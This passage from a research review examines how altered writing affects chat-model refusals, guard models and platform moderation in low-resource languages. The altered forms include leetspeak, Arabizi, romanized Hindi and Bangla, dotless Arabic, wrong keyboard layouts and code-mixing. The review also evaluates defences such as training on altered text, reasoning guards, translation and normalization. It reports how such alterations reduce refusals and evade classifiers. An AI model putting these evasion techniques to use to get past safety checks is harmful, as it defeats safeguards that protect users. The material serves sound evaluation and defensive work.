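Leetspeak lowered refusals by 50 points in English, while Arabizi lowered them by 68 in Arabic and ITRANS by 61 in Hindi. The comparison is rough because changing the script of a whole sentence alters it more than replacing some letters with digits. Also, neither Arabic nor Hindi is a low-resource language.

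### Can the models read the altered requests?

Off-topic replies suggest that the models couldn't understand the altered requests. Bin Safi tested this without asking the models to respond to the requests, so that a refusal could not count as evidence of understanding.

In one test, six models converted requests from ITRANS back into Hindi script, and their output was compared with the originals. Five of the six produced a recognizable version of more than 97% of the requests. The standard was lenient, because a character similarity of 0.5 was enough to count as recognizable. A model can also convert letters without understanding the words.

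In the other test, a model had to choose the meaning of an altered request from four options. The wrong options were other requests with similar wording. Bin Safi read the model's choice from the probabilities it assigned to the letters A to D. Because small models often favor one letter, he put the right answer in each position in turn. He also checked whether the model could match a request to an exact copy of that request, and left out the six of 18 combinations of model and written form that failed.

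Qwen3-4B chose the right meaning for Arabizi requests from a set of Arabic options 78.5% of the time, where guessing would score 25%. But it refused or answered only 4% of the same requests when it received them as ordinary prompts. The Arabic options might sound enough like the Arabizi to reveal the answer, so Bin Safi repeated the test with English options, and Qwen3-4B scored 56.5%. Assuming it guessed at random whenever it couldn't identify the meaning, it identified about 71% of the meanings with Arabic options and 42% with English ones, both far above 4%.

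Picking the right meaning from four options is easier than working it out unaided, so these scores probably overstate how well the models understand the requests in normal use. But a total failure to understand the requests can't explain the lost refusals. Across the valid combinations, the models refused 18% of the altered requests whose meaning they could identify and 8% of the others.

If the models can recover the meaning of altered text but usually don't, making them do so first should restore refusals. Bin Safi asked five models to rewrite each altered request in its normal script, then gave each model its own rewrite as a new request. Refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations, stayed the same in one and fell in three. The averages differ greatly between written forms.

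| Written form | Refusals, altered | Refusals, decoded first | Refusals, original script |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITRANS | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| Leetspeak | 51% | 59% | 99% |
| Arabizi | 22% | 24% | 93% |

Decoding the text first closed more than half of the gap for ITRANS but barely narrowed it for Arabizi, which is the form people actually type. Arabizi has no fixed spelling, so the models decoded it less accurately and often lost the harmful meaning. Each combination used only 50 requests, so the smaller changes reflect only a few replies.

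Larger models may behave differently. Gemma-3-27B, the largest in the study, refused 74% of Arabizi requests, far more than most of the others. But it also gave more on-topic answers in Arabizi than any other model, and 4% of its Arabizi replies contained specific harmful content, also the highest share. As models get better at reading altered text, misreading will prevent fewer harmful answers.

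The conflict with IndicJR comes mostly from scoring. IndicJR counts a reply in a broken format as abstaining, so confused replies can lower its attack success rate. The same replies would raise a success rate that counts every reply without a refusal as a success.

### Bangla insults with added spaces

Habib, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, measured comprehension directly by asking five chat models to explain 53 Bangla insults and their closest English equivalents. Annotators marked whether each explanation was right.

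| | Bangla | English |
|---|---|---|
| Explained correctly, normal spelling | 89.1% | 97.0% |
| Explained correctly, spaces between letters | 76.2% | 87.5% |
| Reply repeats the insult, normal spelling | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| Reply repeats the insult, spaces between letters | 68.7% | 45.3% |

Adding spaces lowered comprehension by 12.8 points in Bangla and 9.4 in English, or 34 and 25 more failures out of 265 replies in each language. Bangla's extra drop of 3.4 points, or nine replies, could easily be chance. English was already 8 points ahead without the added spaces, which accounts for most of the 11-point advantage that Habib and colleagues emphasize.

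Romanizing the Bangla insults lowered the models' average comprehension of them by 5.3 points, to 83.8%. Comprehension rose by 17 points for the open model gpt-oss-120b but fell by 17 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Without gpt-oss-120b, the average loss is about 11 points.

Added spaces also made the models repeat the insults less often. Habib and colleagues read the replies and found that the models were often confused or complained about the format instead of deliberately avoiding the word, so they call the apparent gain in safety a "containment mirage".

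Confusion can't fully explain the English results. The models explained 87.5% of the spaced English insults correctly but repeated only 45.3%, so at least 42% of the replies explained the insult correctly without repeating it. Whatever the cause, repeating a word is a poor measure of harm when someone has asked what it means, since a dictionary also prints the words it defines.

### Measuring comprehension in a classifier

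A chat model that misinterprets a harmful request usually gives a harmless reply, but a classifier that makes the same mistake may pass the request to a larger chat model that interprets it correctly. A study of classifiers should therefore test comprehension separately, using the same altered items as the safety test.

The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) uses a simple test for chat models: whether the reply is in the language of the prompt. The tested model usually passed in Swahili but often failed in Tigrinya and Oromo. The test is only a rough guide to whether a model understood the prompt, because it may understand an Oromo question but answer in English, or misunderstand the question and still answer in Oromo.

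Bin Safi's four-option test would suit guard models built from chat models, if they can still answer multiple-choice questions. A small classifier such as HerBERT can't answer questions, but researchers could train a copy of it to identify the topics of clean, harmless texts, then measure how much accuracy it loses when they alter those texts.

In an invented example, a guard catches 100 harmful prompts in Bangla script, and a researcher then romanizes them.

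| | Meaning identified | Meaning not identified |
|---|---|---|
| Still flagged | 45 | 5 |
| Missed | 15 | 35 |

The guard misses half of the romanized prompts, and in 35 of those 50 misses it also fails to identify the prompt's meaning. More romanized training text might help with these. In the other 15, the guard can identify the meaning but still labels the prompt safe, so the developer should also check the threshold and the safety labels. The five prompts that it flags without identifying their meaning may be lucky guesses, or the guard may be more likely to flag text because it is romanized. Testing it on harmless romanized prompts would show which, because in the second case it would flag many of them too.

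## Evidence from deployed moderation systems

The tests described so far use text that researchers wrote, translated or altered. Evidence on what people do on real platforms comes mainly from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili (Swahili), Tamil and Quechua. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the four languages.

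| Language | Survey respondents | Interviews | Had content removed or restricted | Changes of wording that users described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maghrebi Arabic | 111 | 14 | 41% | Unusual spelling, symbols and emojis, avoiding certain words |
| Kiswahili | 143 | 23 | 22% | None |
| Tamil | 147 | 17 | 58% | Latin letters, mixing with English, asterisks, added spaces, reordered letters |
| Quechua | 161 | 15 | 42% | Writing in Quechua instead of Spanish |

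Across the four surveys, 41% of respondents said that a platform had removed or restricted something they posted. The CDT researchers give no figure for the share who alter their text. Their evidence on altered text comes from interviews and focus groups, which can show that a tactic exists but not how common it is.

The surveys reached frequent social media users, who may differ from other speakers. *Our Content Should Be Treated Differently* (Thakur, 2026) reports that 85% of respondents to the Quechua survey had a university or postgraduate degree. The gap between Tamil and Kiswahili also does not show that classifiers make more mistakes in Tamil, because most of the Tamil respondents who had lost posts described them as political, and platforms may treat such posts more strictly in any language.

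### Why users alter their posts

Many of the people who described these tactics wanted to protect posts they considered legitimate. For *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, Elswah (2024) held five focus groups with more than 25 internet users and content creators in Tunisia, Morocco and Algeria. The fieldwork took place during the war in Gaza, and participants said that platforms were removing posts about Palestine or quietly showing them to fewer people. One Moroccan creator usually had 20,000 viewers for a story but barely 1,000 when it mentioned Palestine.

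Some users therefore write Arabic without its dots. Several Arabic letters differ only in the number or position of their dots. A fluent reader can usually work out a dotless word from context, but a classifier receives different characters. Elswah gives the example of the greeting "blessed Friday", written without dots and with extra spaces. Other users replace letters with numbers, or post a watermelon emoji in place of the Palestinian flag.

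Content creators also noticed that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allah Akbar" ("God is the greatest"). People use the phrase in prayer and to express joy, but a classifier may associate it with terrorism. If someone respells the phrase in a happy comment and the comment stays visible, the altered spelling has prevented a false positive.

It is unclear how well the tactics work. Language-technology researchers and company employees told Elswah that the tactics may work for a while, but that platforms keep retraining their classifiers, so users have to keep inventing new tactics. Nobody in the study compared the reach of the same message in ordinary and dotless spelling. The Moroccan creator's viewing figures don't show whether dotless spelling works either, because a platform can reduce the reach of a whole account or topic, in which case the spelling might make no difference.

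*Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media* (Bhatia and Elswah, 2025) reports that Tamil speakers described both harassment and efforts to protect themselves. An activist who often faced abuse said that people put asterisks in words to escape moderation. Another participant said that people replaced the everyday word for "dog" with the classical one, or changed the order of its letters. Other users feared that platforms would wrongly remove their political posts.

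Participants said much of the romanized Tamil online exists because Latin keyboards are widely available and Tamil ones are hard to get, though some also used it to avoid moderation.

The users' own explanations for removals are also uncertain. Of 83 Tamil respondents who had had content removed, 55 thought the platform wanted to silence their opinion, 12 said they had broken its rules, and only one said the platform didn't understand their language. But users seldom learn how a platform made its decision, so if a classifier misread a harmless political post, the removal would look like censorship to the person who wrote it.

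### When changing language is enough

Thakur's *Moderating Quechua Content on Social Media* examines moderation in Quechua, a group of indigenous South American languages with about 10 million speakers. Some people told the CDT researchers that they wrote a post in Quechua when they expected a platform to remove the Spanish version. This suggests that moderation is weak in Quechua even when the spelling is unaltered. Someone who can get a correctly spelled Quechua post past the filter has no reason to misspell it, so a lack of misspellings would not mean that the classifier handles them well.

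A misspelling would be hard to define in Quechua because the language is mostly spoken and has few firm spelling rules, so people spell words differently even within one dialect. One content creator filters abusive comments on her page with a word list, which can miss ordinary spelling variants as easily as deliberately disguised words. A moderator told Thakur that hate in indigenous languages usually takes a whole phrase rather than a single term, which limits what any word list can do.

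Kiswahili speakers did not describe deliberately changing spellings. They were also the least likely to report removals, so they may have had less reason to try. But Elswah (2024), in *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media*, found plenty of ordinary variation that could cause classifier errors. Many speakers mix Kiswahili with English, and young people in Nairobi use Sheng, a fast-changing variety that picks up words from songs and memes. A classifier trained on last year's Sheng could miss new expressions even when users aren't trying to evade moderation.

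### What happens to a post on a platform

Laboratory tests measure only how a classifier labels an altered post, but a platform may add other steps before and after the classifier, such as translation. One social media company told the CDT researchers that it sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review, and moderators in India may see Tamil posts only in English translation. If the translation software mishandles a misspelled word, the meaning may be lost before anyone judges the post. The software could also recognize the word and translate it into standard English, which would remove the misspelling. Experiments on the original Tamil can't show which happens more often.

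Outsiders may not know whether a platform has a classifier for a language. After the 2019 Easter Sunday attacks in Sri Lanka, critics said one US company had no classifiers in Tamil or Sinhala. A policy lead told Bhatia and Elswah that the company eventually deployed a tool called "Green Lantern" but kept it secret. The policy lead believed it was a hate-speech classifier. If an abusive Tamil post stays online, outsiders may therefore not be able to tell whether no classifier checked it, the classifier failed on ordinary Tamil, or the poster evaded it by altering the spelling.

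A researcher at a social media company told Elswah that many models trained on Moroccan or Algerian Arabic do worse than those trained on Modern Standard Arabic. Researchers also said that the training data contains too little Arabizi, or Arabic typed in Latin letters. Neither statement came with figures. They suggest that classifiers for Maghrebi Arabic are weak, but we can't use them to estimate how much worse the classifiers get when someone alters a post.

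Posts that a classifier labels with low confidence often go to human moderators, as in the Tamil-English experiment in which mixing the languages more than doubled the review load. Some moderators told the CDT researchers that they had to handle 700 to 1,000 items a day, which would leave at most about 40 seconds per item in an eight-hour shift. Moderators also may not know the dialect. Companies assign posts from the Gulf to Tunisian moderators and posts from Tanzania to Kenyan moderators. In Tanzania, *shoga* can mean "friend", but Kenyans are more likely to understand it as "gay". Moderators' decisions are therefore an unreliable ground truth for the classifier.

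### Real posts in 15 African languages

Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) built *AfriHate*, a dataset of posts from Twitter (now X) in 15 African languages, and had native speakers label the posts as hateful, abusive or neutral. They were responding to two documented failures in much of the Global South: platforms left harmful posts unmoderated, and they censored harmless ones by searching for keywords without considering context. AfriHate doesn't measure how often either failure occurs.

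Collecting the posts was difficult because keywords are a poor guide to abuse. When Muhammad and colleagues searched for hateful and abusive terms, most of the Hausa posts in a trial sample were neutral. *Aboki*, for instance, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. The team had to ask native speakers to pick out likely abuse before the main labelling began.

Standard tools for identifying a post's language also did badly, partly because people mix languages and write some of them in more than one script. Muhammad and colleagues trained their own tool. A platform that chooses a classifier based on the detected language could send a mixed-language Hausa post to an English classifier.

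The native speakers also often disagreed about the labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement ranged from 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and Zulu. With three labels, this means two annotators gave the same label to about 64% of posts at the low end and 87% at the high end. By comparison, annotators almost always agreed on the clear-cut prompts that Azime and colleagues used to test guard models. When a classifier appears to mislabel a real post, native speakers may often disagree about the correct label.

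AfriHate contains some unconventional writing. One Xhosa post includes the phrase "sunday skul", and one Zulu post repeats a vowel many times, as people do for emphasis. But its collection methods probably left out much of the deliberately altered text, because a keyword search misses a disguised keyword unless the disguised form is also on the keyword list. Muhammad and colleagues then removed invisible characters and converted Latin-script posts to lower case, which erased two possible kinds of alteration. This cleaning is sensible for a hate-speech dataset, but a classifier could do well on the cleaned posts and still fail on the originals.

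### How people's alterations differ from a program's

Ye, Le and Lee (2023) built *NoisyHate* to test classifiers on alterations that people had actually used in English. They took comments from a large public toxicity dataset, trained a classifier to find the most important word in each, and replaced that word with a variant collected from social media. Because a program selected the words to replace, the dataset does not show how often people alter their posts or which words they alter.

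Ye and colleagues sorted the variants into five types, illustrated here with harmless words.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Repeated letters | weather → weatherrrr |
| Missing letters | weather → weathr |
| Numbers or symbols for letters | weather → we@ther |
| Mixed capitals | weather → wEaThEr |
| Capitals that pick out a second word | carpets → carPETs |

The last type differs most from a typo generator's output, because the capitals add a joke or an insult. A program that swaps neighboring keys would create it only by accident. Crowd workers judged whether each altered sentence was a good example of human writing, and they accepted this type most often. They kept 88.8% of the sentences with a second word in capitals, but less than 70% of those with missing letters or symbols. After these checks, 1,339 of the original 2,120 sentences remained.

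Results on published alterations can quickly go out of date. Ye and colleagues retested four comments that earlier researchers had altered to fool Perspective API. They had originally scored between 0.07 and 0.27 for toxicity, but in 2022 they scored between 0.55 and 0.88. With a threshold of 0.7, the service would have flagged three of the four. This fits what the company researcher told Elswah about retraining. But four well-known examples can't show that Perspective had become robust in general, and Ye and colleagues report that human-written variants could still fool it.

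No equivalent of NoisyHate appears to exist for a low-resource language. The closest resource the CDT researchers describe is the Indian group Tattle's list of more than 600 slurs in Indian languages, including Tamil. Tattle keeps adding misspellings and mixed-language terms to it, but a test would also need labelled posts, each in an altered and an unaltered version.

To fill the gap, someone would have to collect variants from speakers of each language, and keep collecting them as habits change. Translating the English examples would not be enough, because two of the five types depend on capital letters, which the Tamil, Bangla, Arabic and Ethiopic scripts don't have. Translation would also miss dotless Arabic, which has no real counterpart in English.

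### The posts that nobody can count

Observers of a live platform usually see only the posts that moderation has left online, and similar counts of abusive posts in two languages can result from very different miss rates. Suppose people write 1,000 abusive comments in Spanish and 100 in Quechua, and a platform removes 90% of the Spanish ones and none of the Quechua ones. A researcher who arrives afterwards will find 100 in each language, although the miss rate is 10% in Spanish and 100% in Quechua.

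Thakur analyzed 28,625 comments on videos by six Quechua women, but could include only comments still on TikTok and YouTube. Creators said in interviews that platforms often filtered abusive words in Spanish but not in Quechua. The comments alone can't confirm this, because nobody outside the companies knows how many comments the platforms had already removed.

Thakur's classifier also could not reliably find the abuse that remained. It was a version of the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa, trained for this task on English and Spanish posts, but about 31% of the comments were entirely or mostly in Quechua. It flagged 15.3% of all comments. When Thakur dropped the Quechua comments and kept only labels with a probability of at least 0.7, the share fell to 5.9%. Because the languages and the threshold changed together, the drop is little help in estimating how much abuse there is in Quechua. Even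 in Spanish, many of the comments that the model labelled as threats were questions about where the creator lived, which could be menacing or friendly.

### Accuracy rates under the Digital Services Act

Companies could measure aspects of their moderation systems that outsiders can't. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, separately for each official EU language. These include smaller languages such as Maltese, Irish and Latvian, but not Tamil, Kiswahili, Quechua or Arabic, regardless of how many people in Europe speak them.

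The Act gives no formula for accuracy. A platform might recheck a sample of its automated removals, or count how many it reverses on appeal. Either method measures how often a removal was wrong, but not how many harmful posts the system missed. The following invented figures for one language show the difference.

| | Unaltered posts | Altered posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, removed | 900 | 50 | 950 |
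| Harmful, missed | 600 | 450 | 1,050 |
| Harmless, removed | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Share of removals that were wrong** | 4.8% | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| **Miss rate** | 40% | 90% | 52.5% |

The platform could report that 95% of its automated removals were correct, although it missed more than half of the harmful posts and nine in ten of the altered ones. If the system got worse and removed no altered posts, its published error rate would improve slightly, from 5.0% to 4.8%.

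Error rates based on appeals can also be too low because many people don't appeal. If 50 of a platform's 1,000 removals were wrong but it reversed only five, its error rate would appear to be 0.5%. In a language with little traffic, a single decision can change the rate a lot. With 40 automated removals in Maltese, one more reversal would raise it by 2.5 percentage points.

A rate for each language still combines altered and unaltered posts. Latvian and Irish both use marks that people may leave off when typing, as in *ludzu* for *lūdzu* ("please") or *failte* for *fáilte* ("welcome"). To measure the effect of missing marks, a platform would have to report these posts separately and include a sample of those it left online. It would also have to identify each post's language correctly. Muhammad and colleagues found that, for African languages, this is hardest when posts mix languages or scripts,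 so some altered text may be counted under the wrong language.

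## Experiments with defences

Developers have tried to make safety classifiers more reliable outside clean English by varying the training data, having the model reason before it classifies, drawing on related languages, translating the text and correcting its spelling. They have mostly tested these defences on clean text in many languages, or on altered text in languages with plenty of data. The main exception is BanglaShield, in which training on three written forms of Bangla recovered most of the performance lost to romanization.

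### Training on altered text

The most direct defence is to train a classifier on the kinds of text it will have to handle. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, did this with 2,294 pairs of Korean sentences, one toxic and one neutral in each pair. To build the dataset, called KOTOX, a program made three altered copies of every pair, applying two, three or four kinds of change to each copy. It followed rules that experts in Korean had based on disguised reviews from sites such as Agoda and Google Maps. The changes include substituting similar-sounding letters, look-alike characters or Latin letters, reordering syllables and adding emojis. For example, 공부 망했어요 ("my studying went badly") becomes "Gongbu mang했어요".

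Lee and colleagues trained three existing toxicity classifiers on either the clean or the altered sentences. The table shows their F1 scores.

| Classifier | Training text | Clean test | Altered test | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R (multilingual) | Clean | 95.1 | 53.7 | 41.4 |
| XLM-R (multilingual) | Altered | 96.3 | 89.6 | 6.7 |
| RoBERTa | Clean | 91.9 | 70.0 | 21.9 |
| RoBERTa | Altered | 92.0 | 85.0 | 7.1 |
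| HateBERT | Clean | 76.7 | 65.9 | 10.8 |
| HateBERT | Altered | 77.2 | 71.7 | 5.5 |

Training on altered text reduced the number of points XLM-R lost on such text from 41 to 7, without lowering its score on clean text. Training on clean text slightly lowered its score on altered text, from 56.8 before any training on these sentences to 53.7. Similarly, losses in the Polish typo test were largest after training on the most clean text.

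The same program altered the training and test sentences, so the classifiers had been trained on every kind of alteration in the test. The results therefore don't show how well the classifiers would handle new kinds. Lee and colleagues report only F1, so the defence's effect on false alarms is unknown. The study also used Korean, which is not a low-resource language.

### Why the harmless examples need altering too

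KOTOX contains altered versions of both its neutral and toxic sentences. Without the altered neutral sentences, a classifier could learn to treat odd spelling as a sign of harm.

Adding misspellings only to the harmful training examples can teach a classifier to treat misspellings as a sign of harm. For example, if a developer misspells half of the harmful examples and only 1% of the harmless ones contain a misspelling, misspellings are 50 times as common in the harmful examples. A classifier that learns this pattern will multiply the odds of harm by 50 when a message contains a misspelling. Based on its words alone, a harmless message about football might have odds of 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%. One typo raises the odds to 50 to 20, or 71%, and the classifier flags the message. If the developer also misspells half of the harmless examples, misspellings are about equally common in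 both groups, and the probability stays near 5%.

A test that alters only harmful text would hide this mistake and even reward it, since the classifier would catch nearly every misspelled item.

### A guard trained on disguised Russian

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained a small guard model (0.6 billion parameters) for Russian and English. Of its 464,092 training examples, 38,729 were altered, including both harmful and harmless ones. They tested the model on 345 harmful and 450 harmless Russian requests, each in its original form and in up to eight altered forms.

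| Form of the request | In the training data? | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| All lower case | No | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| All capitals | No | 7.0% | 17.3% |
| Random capitals | Yes | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Added symbols | Yes | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| Symbols in place of letters | Yes | 12.2% | 12.7% |
| Latin letters | Yes | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 12.5% | 26.2% |
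| Informal rewriting | No | 30.7% | 10.7% |

Using the wrong keyboard layout means typing Russian with the keyboard set to English, so that привет ("hi") comes out as "ghbdtn". Across all eight alterations, misses rise from 4.1% to 12.3% and false alarms from 5.3% to 13.9%. The false alarm rate is 1.6% on a larger set of 4,234 clean harmless requests, but most of those have no altered version, so 5.3% is the fairer starting point.

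Training a classifier on a particular alteration seems to help it catch that alteration. When Oblakov and colleagues removed the keyboard-layout examples from the training data for an earlier version of the classifier, its miss rate on that alteration rose from 36% to 63%, so training on the other alterations did not make up for the missing examples.

Reducing false alarms usually increased missed harmful requests, and vice versa. None of the extra data mixtures tried in six later rounds of training improved both error rates on altered text. One round lowered false alarms on text typed in the wrong keyboard layout from 26.2% to 22.2%, but raised misses on altered harmful requests from 9.7% to 11.6%. Every version of the model had the same number of parameters, so either the training data or the model's small size could be the obstacle.

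A comparison with other guards on the same Russian test suggests that size or general training may matter as much as practice with disguises.

| Guard | Misses, clean | Misses, altered | False alarms, clean | False alarms, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro 0.6B | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 14% | 21% | 7% | 12% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol 0.5B | 22% | 41% | 4% | 8% |
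| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

The false-alarm rates for clean text in this table come from the larger set, so only the miss rates give a paired comparison of clean and altered text. HiveTraceGuard-Pro misses the smallest share of altered harmful text in the table, but its miss rate rises from clean to altered text by about as much as those of the two Qwen3Guard models. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard misses slightly more altered harmful text but raises far fewer false alarms. HiveTraceGuard-Pro has an advantage on this test because its developers wrote it and used it to choose between versions.

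Llama Guard 4 misses far fewer harmful requests after the alterations, but it flags 24% of the harmless ones. One would expect both results from a guard that is more likely to flag unusual text.

F1 would be misleading here because harmful requests make up about 8% of the clean set and 43% of the altered one. The smaller Qwen3Guard's F1 rises from 0.63 on clean requests to 0.81 on altered ones, even though both of its error rates get worse.

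Oblakov and colleagues did not train a version with only the harmful examples altered, so the benefit of altering both harmful and harmless examples remains unmeasured. Among the chat models' replies in their training data, alterations are about 2.4 times as common in harmful replies as in harmless ones. The altered replies include 1.68 harmful ones for every harmless one, compared with 0.70 in the training data as a whole. The test alters only requests, so we don't know whether the guard wrongly flags misspelled harmless replies more often.

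### Reasoning before the label

Writing out its reasoning might help a guard interpret a mixed-language prompt before judging it. In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) built such a guard from Llama 3.1 8B. They first trained it to write a short explanation and then a label, using explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote for about 30,000 labelled English prompts and for translations of 2,000 of them into Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct labels as the prompts grew harder, with more slang and local references.

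To test code-mixing, Yang and colleagues combined English with one other language at a time. Every prompt in this test counts as harmful, so precision is always 100% and F1 depends only on the miss rate:

miss rate = 1 − F1 / (2 − F1).

The miss rates below are approximate, because the published F1 scores for mixed prompts are averages over several languages.

| Guard | Reasons first? | F1, English | F1, mixed | Misses, English | Misses, mixed |
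|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | Yes | 98.2 | 96.7 | 4% | 6% |
| GuardReasoner | Yes | 95.4 | 93.0 | 9% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 3 | No | 80.7 | 77.1 | 32% | 37% |
| WildGuard | No | 95.2 | 81.8 | 9% | 31% |
| DuoGuard | No | 90.6 | 71.2 | 17% | 45% |

The two guards that reason lose the least performance, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that reasoning makes guards more robust. But the miss rate of Llama Guard 3, which does not reason, rises by about 5 points, close to GuardReasoner's 4. DuoGuard has only half a billion parameters, so its large loss may have more to do with size than with a lack of reasoning. DuoGuard's F1 fell by 19.4 points on the first set of prompts and by 5.5 on a second.

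Reasoning before labelling looks more useful when a harmful question is left intact but surrounded by harmless questions in another language. In that test, F1 fell from 96.5 to 92.4 for MrGuard and from 85.1 to 78.8 for GuardReasoner, which both reason first, and from 77.1 to 8.7 for Llama Guard 3, which does not. The guards also differ in training data, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Yang and colleagues tested several versions of MrGuard, but none that labelled prompts without reasoning first.

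Neither test includes prompts labelled harmless, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Swahili is the only language in the code-mixing test that researchers often call low-resource, and its results are reported only as part of the average. A separate score would have been informative because MrGuard was not trained on Swahili.

### Help from related languages

If a classifier learns to recognize harm in Hindi, some of that ability may carry over to Marathi. *CREST* relies on this to cover languages with no labelled examples. It translated the same prompts into 100 languages, averaged the internal activity of the multilingual model XLM-R for each language, and sorted the languages into eight groups by similarity. It then trained a classifier on one or two well-resourced languages from each group, 13 in total.

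The approach works well on clean text by the paper's own measure. The larger version's F1, averaged over six test sets, ranges from 82.6 to 86.3 in 11 low-resource languages outside its training data, compared with 86.3 in English. In a separate experiment, a classifier trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, and one trained on Assamese scored 84.7.

These averages are a poor measure of false alarms, because some of the test sets consist mainly of harmful prompts. JailbreakBench may be an exception, since it has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. If *CREST*'s test used both halves, a classifier that flagged everything would score 67. The larger version of the CREST classifier scores 78 in English, 71 in Hausa and 69 in Thai.

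*CREST* also scores about 92 to 93 on prompts that mix many languages, compared with 53 for DuoGuard. But these are attack prompts, so the high scores could again come from flagging too much. The paper doesn't report results for misspelled or romanized text in a low-resource language. Similarity between languages might not help much with romanized text, since *CREST* grouped the languages by their usual written form, and romanized Bangla could resemble English or Indonesian more than Bangla script.

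In *SEALGuard*, Shan, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained their model on every language in its test, so the results don't show transfer to unseen languages. They machine-translated prompts into Burmese, Chinese, Indonesian, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and used 5% of them, with the English originals, to adapt a Southeast Asian chat model. The model caught 15% of the harmful prompts before this training and 97.2% afterwards, with a precision of 98.9%. Given the number of test prompts, that implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%.

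The scores are probably too high, because the harmful and harmless prompts come from different datasets. The harmless ones are instructions from the Alpaca dataset, so a model could learn to recognize Alpaca's style. Shan and colleagues also added disguises, such as role-play stories and simple codes, only to harmful prompts. SEALGuard caught more than 95% of each type, but it may have learned to treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm. Testing it on harmless requests with the same disguises would show whether it had.

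### Translating before classifying

Another approach is to translate everything into English, where classifiers work best. In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built a three-part system that identifies the language, translates the text into English, and uses a 3-billion-parameter model to write an assessment and a label. They extended the translation model from about 50 languages to 132.

| | English | Average of the other languages |
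|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% | 70% |
| Harmful text missed | 4% | 35% |
| Harmless text flagged | 1% | 23% |

The classifier is the same in both columns, and Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to failed translations. Translation can lower accuracy even in a well-resourced language. In French, X-Guard's accuracy was 70%, compared with 87% for Llama Guard 3, which classified the text without translating it. But in Hindi, X-Guard scored 85% and Llama Guard 3 scored 73%.

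Nobody has tested X-Guard on misspelled text. As with posts that platforms translate for review, the translation could correct a misspelling or lose the word's meaning. Suppose the classifier catches 96% of harmful posts after a good translation and 10% after a bad one. If misspellings reduce the share of good translations from 80% to 50%, the system's detection rate falls from 79% to 53%, although the classifier hasn't changed.

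Romanized text could fail even earlier. If X-Guard mistakes a Bangla message in Latin letters for English, the classifier will receive the message untranslated.

X-Guard classified 83% of 100 test prompts correctly, against 62% for Llama Guard 3. The prompts used Arabic, Maithili, Nepali, Persian and Vietnamese, and each placed a question between two harmless ones. Half of the prompts were harmful. X-Guard has a rule that detects this arrangement and translates it one piece at a time, so the test shows that the rule works on the pattern it was made for.

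### Internal activity and stored examples

*OmniGuard* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) selects the layer of a chat model where translations of the same sentence produce the most similar internal activity, and trains a small harm classifier on that layer's activity. In a multilingual test, it was 11.57% more accurate than the best competing guard. It adds very little computing time because the chat model already calculates this activity when it processes a message.

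Whether this would help with altered text depends on whether a misspelled or romanized request produces activity similar to the original's. Bin Safi's experiments are somewhat encouraging, since chat models could often identify the meaning of altered requests that they failed to refuse. But Oppong and colleagues found that little of the English refusal signal remained in Twi, Hausa or Amharic, even on unaltered text.

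A semantic codebook, a method from April 2026, compares each new prompt with stored examples of harmful ones. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the system flags a prompt if its numbers are close enough to those of a stored example. An operator can extend the system to cover a new kind of harm without retraining. The reported AUC is near 0.7 on the harder test sets, so a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one about 70% of the time.

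An AUC of 0.7 is too low for a filter used alone. In the normal-curve model used earlier, the average scores for harmful and harmless prompts are then only 0.74 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flagged 5% of harmless prompts would catch about 18% of harmful ones.

### Cleaning up the text

*Text normalization* converts variant written forms into a standard one before the text reaches the classifier. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often allows two ways to store the same visible letter. An é, for instance, can be one character or an e followed by an accent. Unicode normalization converts both to a single form. A stronger version also replaces variants such as the wide letter Ａ with an ordinary A.

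Neither version changes the Cyrillic а in "аpple", because it is a separate letter that only looks Latin. Replacing it requires a table of look-alikes, such as the one the Unicode Consortium publishes. Applying the table to every word would turn the Russian word сор ("litter") into the English word "cop", so it is safer to apply it only to words that mix scripts.

Romanized text needs *back-transliteration*, which turns "dhonnobad" back into ধন্যবাদ. This is difficult because "pata" could be পাতা ("leaf") or পাটা ("slab"), and a program has to choose from the context. Bin Safi had chat models decode requests before answering them, which restored many refusals for a fixed romanization of Hindi but very few for informal Arabizi.

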